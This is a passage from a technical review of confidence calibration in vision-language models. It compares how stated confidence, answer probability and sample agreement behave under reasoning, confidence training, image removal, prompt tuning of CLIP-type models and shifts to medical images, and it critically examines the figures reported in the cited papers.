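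| Model | MMMU-Pro: accuracy, ECE | Implied confidence | MathVision: accuracy, ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7%, 0.047 | 78% | 56.0%, 0.111 | 67% |
| o4-mini | 68.7%, 0.174 | 86% | 52.4%, 0.327 | 85% |
| o1 | 70.4%, 0.245 | 95% | 51.0%, 0.447 | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0%, 0.321 | 97% | 43.0%, 0.535 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8%, 0.392 | 93% | 40.8%, 0.580 | 99% |
| InternVL3-78B | 55.1%, 0.387 | 94% | 34.2%, 0.617 | 96% |

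Every model was much less accurate on MathVision, but only o3's implied confidence fell noticeably. The others seem to have stated nearly the same confidence whether the questions were easy or hard for them.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the better calibration of o3 and o4-mini to their ability to use images during reasoning. Accuracy can't explain most of o3's calibration advantage over o1 on MathVision, since the two models differ by 34 points in ECE but only five in accuracy. However, OpenAI trained both o3 and o4-mini and has not published its full training methods, so another part of the training could be responsible.

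The same study presented identical problems as images and as text. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 0.353 with images and 0.008 with text, and GPT-4.1 had 0.111 and 0.007. A model that nearly always states high confidence can have an ECE near 0.01 only if it gets almost everything right, so the higher ECEs with images probably mean that accuracy fell while confidence stayed high.

These models are no longer current, but newer open models, such as the untuned Qwen3-VL-4B in *VL-Calibration*, have the same problem. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested several prompting strategies on LVLMs and found that none reliably improved calibration.

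### The three kinds on the same questions

In a 2025 study of what LVLMs know, Ding and colleagues compared all three kinds of confidence on three models. They used about 500 questions from each of three datasets: Visual7W (questions about the content of photographs), Dyn-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge) and MMMU-Pro. They reduced every confidence to "sure" or "unsure" and measured alignment, the share of answers that were either sure and right or unsure and wrong. For answer probability and sample agreement, they chose the cutoff using separate labelled questions.

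| Kind of confidence, average alignment over three datasets | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | DeepSeek-VL2-16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, fitted threshold | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Sample agreement, fitted threshold | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Stated number, fitted threshold | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Stated "sure" or "unsure" with the answer | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Stated "sure" or "unsure" in a second turn | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

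The third row weakens Ding and colleagues' conclusion that stated confidence is the least reliable of the three. When they asked the models for a number and fitted a threshold to that as well, most of the disadvantage disappeared for LLaVA and DeepSeek-VL2. Much of the gap therefore came from using labelled questions to set the threshold rather than from the kind of confidence.

A fitted threshold can also achieve high alignment without separating right answers from wrong ones. LLaVA got only about 10% of the Dyn-VQA questions right, so marking every answer "unsure" would give an alignment of 0.90, the same as sample agreement achieved. On Visual7W, marking every answer "unsure" would give only 0.58, while answer probability and sample agreement both reached 0.71, so both measures did carry useful information on that dataset.

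Stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. On Dyn-VQA, Qwen2.5-VL was sure of a wrong answer on 14% of questions when it gave its confidence along with the answer, and on 67% when it gave its confidence in a second turn. Ding and colleagues suggest that having its own answer in the conversation biases a model towards confirming that answer.

### How reasoning changes each kind

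A similar effect occurs when a model reasons before answering. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested four LVLMs with and without step-by-step reasoning, leaving their weights unchanged. The datasets were MathVista (visual mathematics), a version of MMMU-Pro with the question inside the image, OK-VQA (general knowledge) and Oxford-IIIT Pets. Sample agreement was measured as the share of ten answers that matched the most common one. The model was also asked whether its answer was correct, and the probability of "yes" was used instead of a stated number.

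| ECE, direct answer → reasoning first | Answer probability | Probability of "yes" | Sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-9B, MathVista | 0.047 → 0.200 | 0.247 → 0.243 | 0.179 → 0.125 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MathVista | 0.214 → 0.224 | 0.326 → 0.233 | 0.242 → 0.135 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MathVista | 0.174 → 0.182 | 0.218 → 0.130 | 0.234 → 0.126 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MathVista | 0.397 → 0.513 | 0.585 → 0.440 | 0.521 → 0.268 |
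| Average, four models on four datasets | 0.245 → 0.322 | 0.341 → 0.327 | 0.337 → 0.236 |

With reasoning, the ECE of answer probability rose in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, while the ECE of sample agreement fell in all 16. InternVL3 on MathVista provides the cleanest comparison because its accuracy barely changed, falling from 63.7% to 62.6% for single answers and staying at 66.0% for majority answers. The changes in ECE must therefore have come from changes in confidence.

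For the Qwen models, accuracy explains more. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B's majority answers on MathVista by 9.5 points, which could account for most of the 10.7-point fall in the ECE of sample agreement. The 32B model's accuracy gain could account for all of its fall in ECE. But agreement also became better at ranking the answers. For the 8B model, the prediction-rejection ratio of agreement rose from 0.345 to 0.684, while the ratio for answer probability fell from 0.432 to 0.219. On pet breeds, however, reasoning made the 8B model's agreement worse at ranking answers, even though its ECE fell.

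Welch and colleagues explain that answer probability suffers because it depends on what the model has already written. If the reasoning ends with "so the object is 3 inches long", the answer "3" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the model measured correctly. Sample agreement avoids this problem because each sample has its own reasoning, so an uncertain model can reach different conclusions.

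They tested the explanation on 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning mentioned its final answer. They masked every mention and recalculated the probability of the same answer, so accuracy could not change. The prediction-rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. For short factual answers, this is strong evidence for the explanation. The test is less clear in mathematics, where masking random tokens also did substantial damage.

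### Comparing a direct answer with a reasoned one

Fine-tuning on short answers often changes a model's output format as well as its knowledge. Suppose a team measures the probability InternVL3 assigns to its MathVista answers after reasoning, fine-tunes it to output only the answer, and measures again. Even if the fine-tuning changed only the format, ECE would fall from 0.200 to 0.047. The team could easily mistake this drop for better calibration. Yaldiz and colleagues' text-only results raise the same doubt.

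Answer probability alone therefore isn't enough to compare a model that answers directly with one that reasons first. Sample agreement is a useful second measure, but it also depends on the format, and in this example it would have moved in the opposite direction, from 0.125 to 0.179. It is safest to test both versions of the model with direct answers and then both with reasoning, if the fine-tuned model can still reason. A team deploying the tuned model in only one format should also report its calibration in that format.

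### Training on confidence targets

Training stated confidence directly requires data with a target confidence for each question. The model's own success rate on a question provides that target, which the correct answer alone does not. If the model answers a question 50 times and gets 35 right, a reasonable target is 0.70. Ten attempts take less compute but give a rougher estimate, with a standard error of about 0.14 at that success rate.

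Wang, Luo and colleagues combine the success rate $q$ with the correctness $z$ of each attempt, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$c^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}z$$

In this example, right attempts have a target of 0.85 and wrong ones 0.35. The average target is still 0.70, but the model now also gets a training signal to distinguish its right attempts from its wrong ones. Their method, CalibSFT, trains the model's confidence on all attempts but trains its reasoning and answers only on right ones, so the model does not learn to copy its mistakes.

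For Qwen3-8B, CalibSFT reduced the ECE of stated confidence in mathematics from 34.4 to 14.2 points. Accuracy fell slightly, from 59.3% to 58.5%, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement. On general questions, which were not in the training data, ECE fell from 46.9 to 25.5 points, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. The model became less overconfident on these questions without becoming better at identifying its errors.

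Some methods use reinforcement learning to reward good calibration, but they can reward only the confidences that a model produces. In all three text models that Wang, Luo and colleagues examined, fewer than 5% of stated confidences were below 0.5. Running CalibSFT before reinforcement learning makes low confidences more common, so more of them can be rewarded. In mathematics, adding CalibSFT before one such method, RLCR, reduced the final ECE from 14.5 to 8.6 points.

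For LVLMs, confidence targets can also come from the image. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to the object each question is about and sets the target by the amount of noise, from 100% for a clear object to 0% for one with the maximum noise. This requires no repeated sampling, but the amount of noise does not determine the probability that the model is right. A model may recognise a blurred steak from the plate around it, or misidentify a clear one, for which the target would still be 100%.

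Success-rate targets reflect the accuracy of the model that produced them, so they will be too low if a team then fine-tunes the model on new answers and its accuracy rises. It therefore makes sense to fine-tune on answers first, then collect the confidence targets on questions outside that training set, since the model may have memorised the answers it was trained on.

### Confidence in what the model saw and how it reasoned

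An LVLM can go wrong by misreading an image or by reasoning badly about an image it read correctly. *VL-Calibration* trains the model to describe the image and state a visual confidence, then to reason and state a second confidence. The harmonic mean of the two serves as the overall confidence:

$$c = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

A visual confidence of 0.9 and a reasoning confidence of 0.3 combine to give 0.45, whereas their ordinary average is 0.60. The lower value is appropriate because a mistake at either stage can make the answer wrong.

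The reward has separate parts for a correct answer, for overall confidence that matches correctness, and for visual confidence that matches an estimate of how reliably the model saw the image. No labels exist for that reliability, so the method estimates it from how much the model's word probabilities change when random masking hides 80% of the image, and from how certain the model is of each word in its description.

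After Qwen3-VL-4B was trained on 12,000 visual reasoning problems, its average ECE over thirteen benchmarks fell from 0.421 to 0.098, though higher accuracy could account for about two-thirds of that drop. The 8B version's average ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071, and higher accuracy could account for less than half of that drop.

*VL-Calibration* lists an AUROC of 0.763 for the original 4B model in one table but 0.524 in its main results, where values on individual benchmarks range from 0.41 to 0.62. The lower figure is far more plausible, so training probably did make the model's confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

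Asking for two confidences barely improved calibration by itself. When the researchers split the confidence but trained only the overall value, ECE was 0.164, compared with 0.167 for RLCR, which uses a single confidence. Adding the visual estimate reduced ECE to 0.121, and penalising wrong answers more heavily where the model was visually uncertain reduced it to 0.098.

### Removing the image

One can test whether a model's confidence depends on the image by asking the same question again with a black image or none. If the image was necessary, confidence should fall to match the model's accuracy without it. That accuracy is not always zero, because some questions can be answered from general knowledge or by eliminating unlikely options.

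*Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* reports that multimodal models were right about half the time on masked images of breast tissue, which was close to chance, but stated an average confidence of 67.6 out of 100. Their confidence was 0.8 points lower on right answers than on wrong ones.

*VL-Calibration* ran a similar test with Qwen3-VL-4B on DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems. Removing the images lowered the original model's average confidence only from 0.926 to 0.698. The drop was larger after RLCR, from 0.937 to 0.532, and largest after the paper's own training, from 0.834 to 0.218. The last result is encouraging, but that training included hiding most of the image, so the test was not entirely new to the model.

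### Medical questions with and without the image

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train the stated confidence of MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 4,000 multiple-choice medical questions from OmniMedVQA. Each question had four versions, with the real image or a black one and with the original answer options or altered ones. They sampled ten answers to each version and used the share that were correct as the target confidence. If the model was right eight times out of ten with the real image and three times with the black one, its confidence should fall by 0.5 when the image is replaced.

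Averaged over three benchmarks, ECE fell by 63% for MedGemma and 70% for Qwen2-VL. The table shows MedGemma's results and the ECE the original model would have had if it had given every answer a confidence of 0.5.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE with constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (trained on) | 0.705 → 0.805 | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 | 0.205 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.455 → 0.463 | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 | 0.045 |
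| MedXpertQA | 0.238 → 0.234 | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 | 0.262 |
| Average | 0.466 → 0.501 | 0.416 → 0.155 | 0.549 → 0.693 | 0.171 |

Accuracy held steady on the two new benchmarks, so the lower ECEs there came from changes in confidence. But on average, a constant confidence of 0.5 would have done nearly as well as the trained model for MedGemma, and better for Qwen2-VL (an ECE of 0.134 compared with 0.169). The loss also pulls confidence towards 0.5, and for MedGemma this pull has four times the weight of matching the success rate. The 60% reduction is therefore weak evidence that the models learned to judge their answers.

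AUROC is better evidence, because it would be 0.5 if the model gave every answer the same confidence. It rose greatly on OmniMedVQA and moderately on PMC-VQA, but on MedXpertQA, the hardest benchmark, confidence still did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On OmniMedVQA, ECE rose because the trained model had become underconfident. Its mean confidence was about 0.64, while its accuracy was 0.805. Mean confidence was 0.72 on right answers and 0.32 on wrong ones.

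A second version of MedGemma, trained on PMC-VQA with a much weaker pull towards 0.5, improved more consistently. ECE fell on all three benchmarks, to an average of 0.123, and accuracy stayed within two points of the original model's on each. AUROC rose to 0.66 on PMC-VQA and 0.73 on OmniMedVQA but remained at chance on MedXpertQA.

### Reading confidence without changing the model

In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) used black images to train a separate confidence estimator and left the LVLM unchanged. The estimator is a small network called a probe. Just before the LVLM starts its answer, the probe reads the LVLM's internal state, the vector it has computed from the image and question, and estimates the probability that the answer will be right.

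The researchers trained the probe on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs, labelled by whether the LVLM had answered correctly. For each correct answer, they added a penalty based on the probe's confidence with the real image, $p_{\text{real}}$, and with a black one, $p_{\text{blank}}$:

$$\max\left(0,\; \gamma - (p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{blank}})\right)$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.2, for example, the penalty is zero only when confidence is at least 0.2 higher with the real image. After training, the probe needs only the real image. The table gives averages over five LVLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 27B, on about 30,500 questions from seven sets.

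| Source of confidence | ECE, percentage points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model calls its answer true | 38.0 | 0.557 |
| Stated confidence | 27.5 | 0.656 |
| Probe trained without black images | 9.3 | 0.766 |
| Probe trained with black images | 7.1 | 0.786 |

All four methods judge the same LVLMs' answers, so differences in accuracy can't explain these results. Most of the improvement comes from using a trained probe at all. The models' internal states evidently contain much information about correctness that their stated confidence doesn't convey. Black images add a smaller benefit, and not for every model. On Qwen3-VL-8B, they raised AUROC from 0.772 to 0.801 but also ECE from 7.5 to 8.9 points.

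The penalty is also too strict for questions that an LVLM can answer correctly from the text alone. The model's confidence in these answers should stay high when the image is removed, but the penalty still lowers it. And the method requires access to the model's internal state, which companies that offer their models only through an online service do not provide.

A probe could help a team that has already fine-tuned an LVLM, because it can improve the confidence estimates without changing the answers. The team would need to train the probe on the fine-tuned model's own internal states and errors, since fine-tuning changes both.

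## Whether calibration holds on new classes and new kinds of image

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred images will later use it on images from other scanners, and perhaps on diseases missing from the training set. A model that is well calibrated on the hospital's own test images may be badly calibrated on these new images. The most detailed vision evidence comes from CLIP-type models, which researchers have tuned on a few images per class and then tested on both those classes and new ones.

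### Tuning on half the classes and testing on both halves

Researchers split a dataset's classes in half. They tune the model on one half, usually with 16 images per class, and measure accuracy and ECE on fresh images from both halves. For example, with 102 species of flower, they tune on 51 (the tuned classes) and test on those 51 and the other 51 (the new classes).

The model can classify new classes without training images because its text encoder produces a label vector for any name. CoOp places the same trained vectors before every class name, so tuning on roses and daffodils also changes the label vector for tulips.

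The model's confidence depends on how much more similar the image is to one label than to the others. For two labels with vectors $w_j$ and $w_k$, and an image with vector $f$, all of length one,

$$\ln\frac{p(j \mid x)}{p(k \mid x)} = 100\,(w_j - w_k)\cdot f$$

The factor of 100 is $1/\tau$ with $\tau = 0.01$, and CoOp changes neither this factor nor $f$. With only two labels whose similarities differ by 0.01, the confidence is 0.73. Moving the label vectors three times as far apart along the same line widens the difference to 0.03 and raises the confidence to 0.95. *M-PFT* derives a related limit: the logarithm above cannot exceed $200\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two label vectors. Confidence can therefore approach 1 only if the label vectors are far enough apart.

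### Nine tuning methods on ten datasets

In October 2026, *M-PFT* compared nine tuning methods on ten datasets of everyday and specialised images. Some methods, such as MaPLe, tune the image encoder's input as well as the prompt.

| Method | Tuned classes: accuracy, % | Tuned classes: ECE, points | New classes: accuracy, % | New classes: ECE, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 69.21 | 3.79 | 74.92 | 4.65 |
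| CoOp | 81.54 | 6.82 | 69.25 | 12.63 |
| ProDA | 78.24 | 4.02 | 70.22 | 9.03 |
| MaPLe | 82.41 | 3.29 | 75.64 | 6.18 |
| CoCoOp | 80.57 | 4.52 | 73.44 | 5.55 |
| PromptSRC | 84.72 | 4.26 | 75.80 | 4.57 |
| ProGrad | 76.61 | 5.15 | 74.03 | 4.52 |
| KgCoOp | 81.72 | 6.37 | 74.07 | 3.90 |
| MMRL | 86.37 | 2.66 | 76.88 | 3.72 |
| HiCroPL | 86.20 | 3.81 | 77.52 | 3.69 |

The paper's text gives the untuned model's ECE on new classes as 4.43, but that is an average over eleven datasets, including ImageNet. The average for the ten in the table is 4.65.

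CoOp nearly tripled ECE on new classes and ProDA nearly doubled it. But five of the nine methods lowered it slightly, so tuning on some classes doesn't have to harm calibration on others.

CoOp's ECE on new classes also varies widely between datasets. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 30.44 for types of aircraft and 20.82 for textures, but for breeds of pet it fell from 3.42 to 1.67. Without ImageNet, the paper's CoOp results average to exactly the values in the table above, so the two papers appear to report the same measurements and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

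The ProDA result is less certain. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average ECE of only 4.27 for ProDA on new classes over eleven datasets. Leaving out ImageNet could raise that average to at most 4.70, so the difference must come from how the two groups trained or tested the model.

### Opposite failures in CoOp and KgCoOp

Wang, Li and Wei (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, explain why two similar methods fail in opposite ways. With CoOp, cross-entropy raises an image's similarity to its own label and lowers its similarity to the others. The image vector is fixed, so the label vectors spread apart. New labels use the same trained prompt vectors, so they spread apart too. This makes the model overconfident on new classes, because its confidence rises without any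 training images to check whether the increase is justified.

KgCoOp penalizes moving a label's vector away from the one the hand-written prompt produces. This keeps the label vectors closer together, which limits confidence on both tuned and new classes. But accuracy on the tuned classes still rises a good deal, so the model becomes underconfident on them.

To test this explanation, Wang, Li and Wei varied the strength of the penalty on UCF101, a dataset of human actions. CoOp, which has no penalty, moved each label vector further from its nearest neighbours. With stronger penalties, these distances were closer to the untuned model's for both tuned and new labels.

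The table shows their averages over eleven datasets. The last row adds their own remedy, dynamic outlier regularization (DOR), to CoOp.

| Version of CLIP | Tuned classes: accuracy, ECE | New classes: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 69.49%, 3.58 | 74.32%, 4.61 |
| CoOp | 82.97%, 3.07 | 61.74%, 14.58 |
| KgCoOp | 82.29%, 5.82 | 72.21%, 4.48 |
| CoOp with DOR | 83.20%, 2.67 | 72.01%, 6.49 |

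The averages suggest the explanation for CoOp is incomplete. Its accuracy on new classes fell by 12.6 points, though Wang, Li and Wei call it "nearly unchanged". Based on the accuracies and ECEs, mean confidence was at least 69.7% before tuning and at most 76.3% afterwards, so it rose by at most 6.6 points and may not have risen at all. Most of CoOp's average overconfidence on new classes seems to come from the model making more mistakes without becoming less confident.

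On some datasets, confidence clearly rose. For new types of aircraft, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues' results imply that mean confidence rose from at most 42% before tuning to about 55% afterwards, if the tuned model was overconfident throughout. Accuracy fell from 36% to 25%.

KgCoOp doesn't keep confidence completely steady either. On the tuned classes, the same arithmetic gives a mean confidence of at most 73.1% before tuning and at least 76.5% after, a rise of at least three points. Accuracy rose by nearly 13 points.

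The papers also disagree about CoOp on its tuned classes. Wang, Li and Wei found it well calibrated, with an ECE of 3.07, while Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues reported 6.35 and described it as underconfident. The aircraft dataset, where ECE was 25.70, accounts for more than a third of that 6.35. They report 35% accuracy on that dataset without temperature scaling and 42% with it. Because temperature scaling can't change a model's answers, the two results must come from different training runs, and the run with the higher ECE may have gone badly.

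### Correcting confidence after tuning

Wang, Wang and colleagues had already proposed a correction called distance-aware calibration (DAC). It lowers confidence in a new class if tuning has moved that class's label vector away from those of the tuned classes. Let $d$ be the average distance from the new label vector to its five nearest tuned label vectors before tuning, and $d'$ the same average afterwards. When the model predicts that class, DAC multiplies all its scores by

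$$\gamma = e^{-(d' - d)}$$

If the average distance grows from 0.5 to 0.8, $\gamma$ is 0.74. With two labels, a confidence of 0.95 then becomes about 0.90. For tuned classes $\gamma$ is 1, so their confidence doesn't change.

DAC reduced CoOp's average ECE on new classes from 13.84 to 7.00. It never changes which label the model chooses, so the reduction didn't come from higher accuracy. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on the tuned classes, reduced ECE on new classes only to 12.95. Fitting the temperature on new classes reduced it to 7.56 but raised ECE on the tuned classes from 2.95 to 13.05, because no single temperature calibrates both well.

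DAC helps less, and can make calibration worse, when a method is already well calibrated. For KgCoOp, it lowered ECE on new classes only from 4.36 to 4.32. In *M-PFT*'s comparison, it raised ECE from 3.90 to 4.57 for KgCoOp and from 3.72 to 4.95 for MMRL.

### Changing the training instead

DOR tries to prevent the problem during tuning. It takes nouns from WordNet, a large database of English words, that are related to the tuned classes but not among them. At each training step, it samples some of these nouns and penalises changes in their label vectors:

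$$L_{\text{DOR}} = 1 - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\cos(w'_b, w_b)$$

Here $B$ is the number of sampled nouns, and $w_b$ and $w'_b$ are a noun's label vectors before and after tuning. KgCoOp limits how far the vectors of the tuned labels move, whereas DOR limits only the vectors of other words.

With DOR, CoOp's ECE on new classes fell from 14.58 to 6.49, and its ECE on tuned classes also fell slightly. The choice of words made little difference, with new-class ECE at 7.33 for random nouns and 6.77 after removing every noun that matched a new class. Using the names of the new classes lowered it to 4.34, but a team would not normally know these in advance.

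DOR raised accuracy on new classes by 10.3 points and lowered ECE by less, 8.1 points. It may therefore have improved calibration entirely by preserving the model's ability to recognise new classes. This still helps users, but it differs from the effect of DAC, which changes only confidence.

*M-PFT* separates the two goals more clearly by testing two penalties on MaPLe. One pushes the tuned labels apart, and the other keeps each label's vector close to its untuned position.

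| Training of MaPLe | ECE, tuned classes | ECE, new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 3.29 | 6.18 |
| Plus pushing labels apart | 2.49 | 6.80 |
| Plus staying close to the untuned labels | 3.25 | 4.28 |
| Plus both | 2.80 | 4.08 |

Pushing labels apart improved calibration on tuned classes but worsened it on new ones. Keeping labels close to their untuned positions helped mainly on new classes. Adding only this second penalty hardly changed accuracy on new classes (75.64% to 75.36%), so the lower ECE must come from the confidence values. These results support the label-spreading account better than CoOp's averages do.

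### A theoretical bound for new image sources

Calibration can also fail when the classes stay the same but the images change, for example from photographs to sketches. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, derived an upper bound on the calibration error in this situation. In simplified form, it is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{tuning}} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + \text{sampling term}$$

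Each $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared difference between the model's confidence and an ideally calibrated predictor's, measured either on new images or on the tuning data. $\Delta$ is the lowest total error that a single model of the same kind could achieve on both sources. The sampling term shrinks as the tuning set grows.

The remaining term depends on the $d$ numbers, or features, that describe each image. Once the features are rescaled to variance 1, their covariance matrix records how strongly each pair varies together, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is its smallest singular value. With two features, $\sigma_{\min}$ is one minus the size of their correlation, so $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is 2 if they are uncorrelated and 20 if their correlation is 0.9. When features largely repeat each other, training can't determine which of them matters, and the model may make errors on new images where they no longer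 vary together.

The proof covers two-class problems and assumes that each feature has the same distribution in both sources, so only the relationships between features differ. It also assumes that every pair of features follows a Gaussian distribution and that the model adds up a separate function of each feature. A new scanner could easily break the first assumption, for example by making every image darker.

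The bound also can't guarantee anything in practice. With rescaled features, $\sigma_{\min}$ is at most 1, so $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is at least $d$. The error on the left is a squared difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1 anyway. The bound is best read as a suggestion of what to improve during training.

Oh and colleagues turned it into a training method called CaRot. CaRot uses a contrastive loss, which matches images with texts as CLIP's original training does, and adds a penalty that encourages a larger $\sigma_{\min}$. It also uses self-distillation, which discourages extreme confidence by training the model to match the predictions of a slowly updated average of its own earlier weights. They fine-tuned all of CLIP on ImageNet, a large labelled set, and tested it on five related collections, including sketches, artworks and unusually difficult photographs.

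| Version of CLIP | ImageNet: accuracy, ECE | Five other collections: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 68.33%, 5.70 | 58.39%, 7.36 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.53%, 8.84 | 57.50%, 21.86 |
| Contrastive loss | 82.69%, 6.35 | 59.40%, 18.36 |
| Contrastive loss and $\sigma_{\min}$ penalty | 82.51%, 6.51 | 59.51%, 18.03 |
| Contrastive loss and self-distillation | 83.03%, 5.23 | 62.28%, 7.72 |
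| CaRot (all three) | 83.13%, 4.70 | 62.55%, 7.91 |

Standard fine-tuning nearly tripled ECE on the other collections while accuracy fell by less than one point, so higher confidence caused almost all of the increase. Self-distillation removed most of that increase. The $\sigma_{\min}$ penalty, the part most specific to the theory, made almost no difference. Even CaRot's ECE was slightly above the untuned model's, though its accuracy was four points higher.

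These results are now mainly of historical interest, but newer work has found the same problem with much smaller training sets. Wang, Li and Wei tuned CLIP with CoOp on 16 images per ImageNet class. Average ECE on four other collections rose from 4.79 to 7.18, and DOR brought it back to 4.89. The effect on calibration varied with the kind of image. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, ECE rose from 8.34 to 15.34 after CoOp, although accuracy stayed at 47.81%. On ImageNet-R, a set of artworks and other renditions, ECE fell from 3.51 to 0.80.

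### Medical images from other sources

In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested eight CLIP-type models on photographs of the retina, microscope images of tissue and chest X-rays. Four were general CLIP models, and four were trained on medical images and text. They tuned most of the models with CoOp on 16 images per class and compared several ways of improving calibration. They ran each of 546 combinations of dataset, model and method with three random seeds, for a total of 1,638 runs.

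In all twelve reported pairings of a model with a type of image, ECE after ordinary CoOp tuning was higher on images from a different source. It averaged 6.7 points when the tuning and test images came from the same dataset and 19.5 when they came from different ones. Accuracy fell from 71% to 53%, so the additional mistakes could account for the whole increase in ECE.

Those averages don't show whether tuning on one source is better or worse than not tuning. The appendix of *MVC-Bench* allows this comparison for six models that graded diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. The table averages their results on three datasets: APTOS, EyePACS and Messidor-2. The last column gives the results after tuning on a fourth dataset, Messidor.

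| Model | Untuned: accuracy, ECE | Tuned on the same dataset: accuracy, ECE | Tuned on Messidor: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 10%, 20.5 | 72%, 4.2 | 52%, 15.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 4%, 34.7 | 71%, 4.2 | 42%, 17.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 4%, 27.5 | 72%, 4.2 | 33%, 33.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 8%, 27.3 | 72%, 4.2 | 44%, 15.8 |
| MedCLIP | 8%, 12.2 | 65%, 5.8 | 53%, 24.0 |
| BioMedCLIP | 61%, 14.1 | 71%, 3.5 | 59%, 15.1 |

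Every model became more accurate and better calibrated when it was tuned and tested on the same dataset. When the models were tuned on Messidor and tested on the other datasets, ECE fell for three and rose for the other three. BioMedCLIP is the most informative case because it was the only model that could do the task reasonably well before tuning. After tuning on Messidor, its accuracy and ECE were both slightly worse on the other datasets.

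Keeping a tuned model close to the untuned one worked well on new classes of everyday images, but it can fail on medical images because it works only if the untuned model is already good at the subject. On six medical datasets that differed from the tuning data, KgCoOp had an average accuracy of 21% and an ECE of 47.1. On the three retinal datasets, its accuracy was only 4% to 10%, similar to untuned CLIP's.

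MedCLIP's chest X-ray results show how much calibration depends on the scale of the similarity scores. Assuming the model was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was 50.1% on one X-ray dataset and 33.5% on the other, and tuning hardly changed either figure. A model that split its probability evenly would produce almost the same values, 50% with two labels and 33.3% with three. Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues point to differences in the medical models' original training data, but a scale factor that is far too small would explain the pattern more simply.

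They also ranked the calibration methods by ECE on the tuning source and again on each new source. Across 30 comparisons, the average rank correlation was −0.06, and no correlation was significantly positive. With so few methods to rank, only strong agreement would have been significant. Three pairs of models have identical accuracy and ECE under one method, which suggests a copying error in the tables. Still, nothing in these results supports choosing a calibration method by its performance on the tuning source.

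The paper's own method, MCM, raises confidence by widening the gap between the right label's score and the others, because most of the tuned models were underconfident on images from their own source. It had the lowest ECE in ten of the twelve pairings on the tuning source, but in only four on new sources. Raising confidence to correct a model on one hospital's images can worsen its calibration on another's.

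### What carries over to LVLMs

The label-spreading mechanism does not apply directly to an LVLM. In a multiple-choice question, the letter B can stand for a different class each time, so the model has no fixed vector for each class that tuning could push away from the rest. DAC and DOR rely on such vectors, so they would need to be redesigned. A version of DOR for LVLMs might penalise changes in the model's answer probabilities on unrelated questions.

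Calibration before tuning also differs. Untuned CLIP is well calibrated on most everyday images, so tuning has more room to worsen its calibration than to improve it. Many released language models are very overconfident before tuning, and fine-tuning improved the calibration of Yaldiz and colleagues' text-only models even on datasets they had not trained on. CoOp's large increase in ECE on new classes is therefore a poor guide to how tuning would affect an overconfident LVLM.

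The more general cause of the failures should carry over. Cross-entropy compares confidence with correct answers only on the training data, so confidence may not match accuracy on other data. This also happens outside prompt tuning. When Wang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both of CLIP's encoders, average ECE on new classes was 13.27, close to CoOp's 13.84.

Zhou, Yang and Zhao's results for Qwen3.5-2B are a small test with an LVLM. On textures it had not trained on, its accuracy rose by 12 points, and its mean confidence rose by about 13 if it was overconfident throughout. CoOp lost accuracy on new textures. Qwen3.5-2B also grew more confident on unfamiliar classes, but it had learned enough about the task for its accuracy to rise almost as much.

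Findings about new image sources probably transfer to LVLMs better than findings about new classes, because an LVLM also depends on an image encoder, whose output can change with a different scanner or tissue stain. BioMedCLIP may be the closest comparison for a strong LVLM, since both can do much of the task before tuning. But *MVC-Bench* covers only classification, not answering questions or writing reports.

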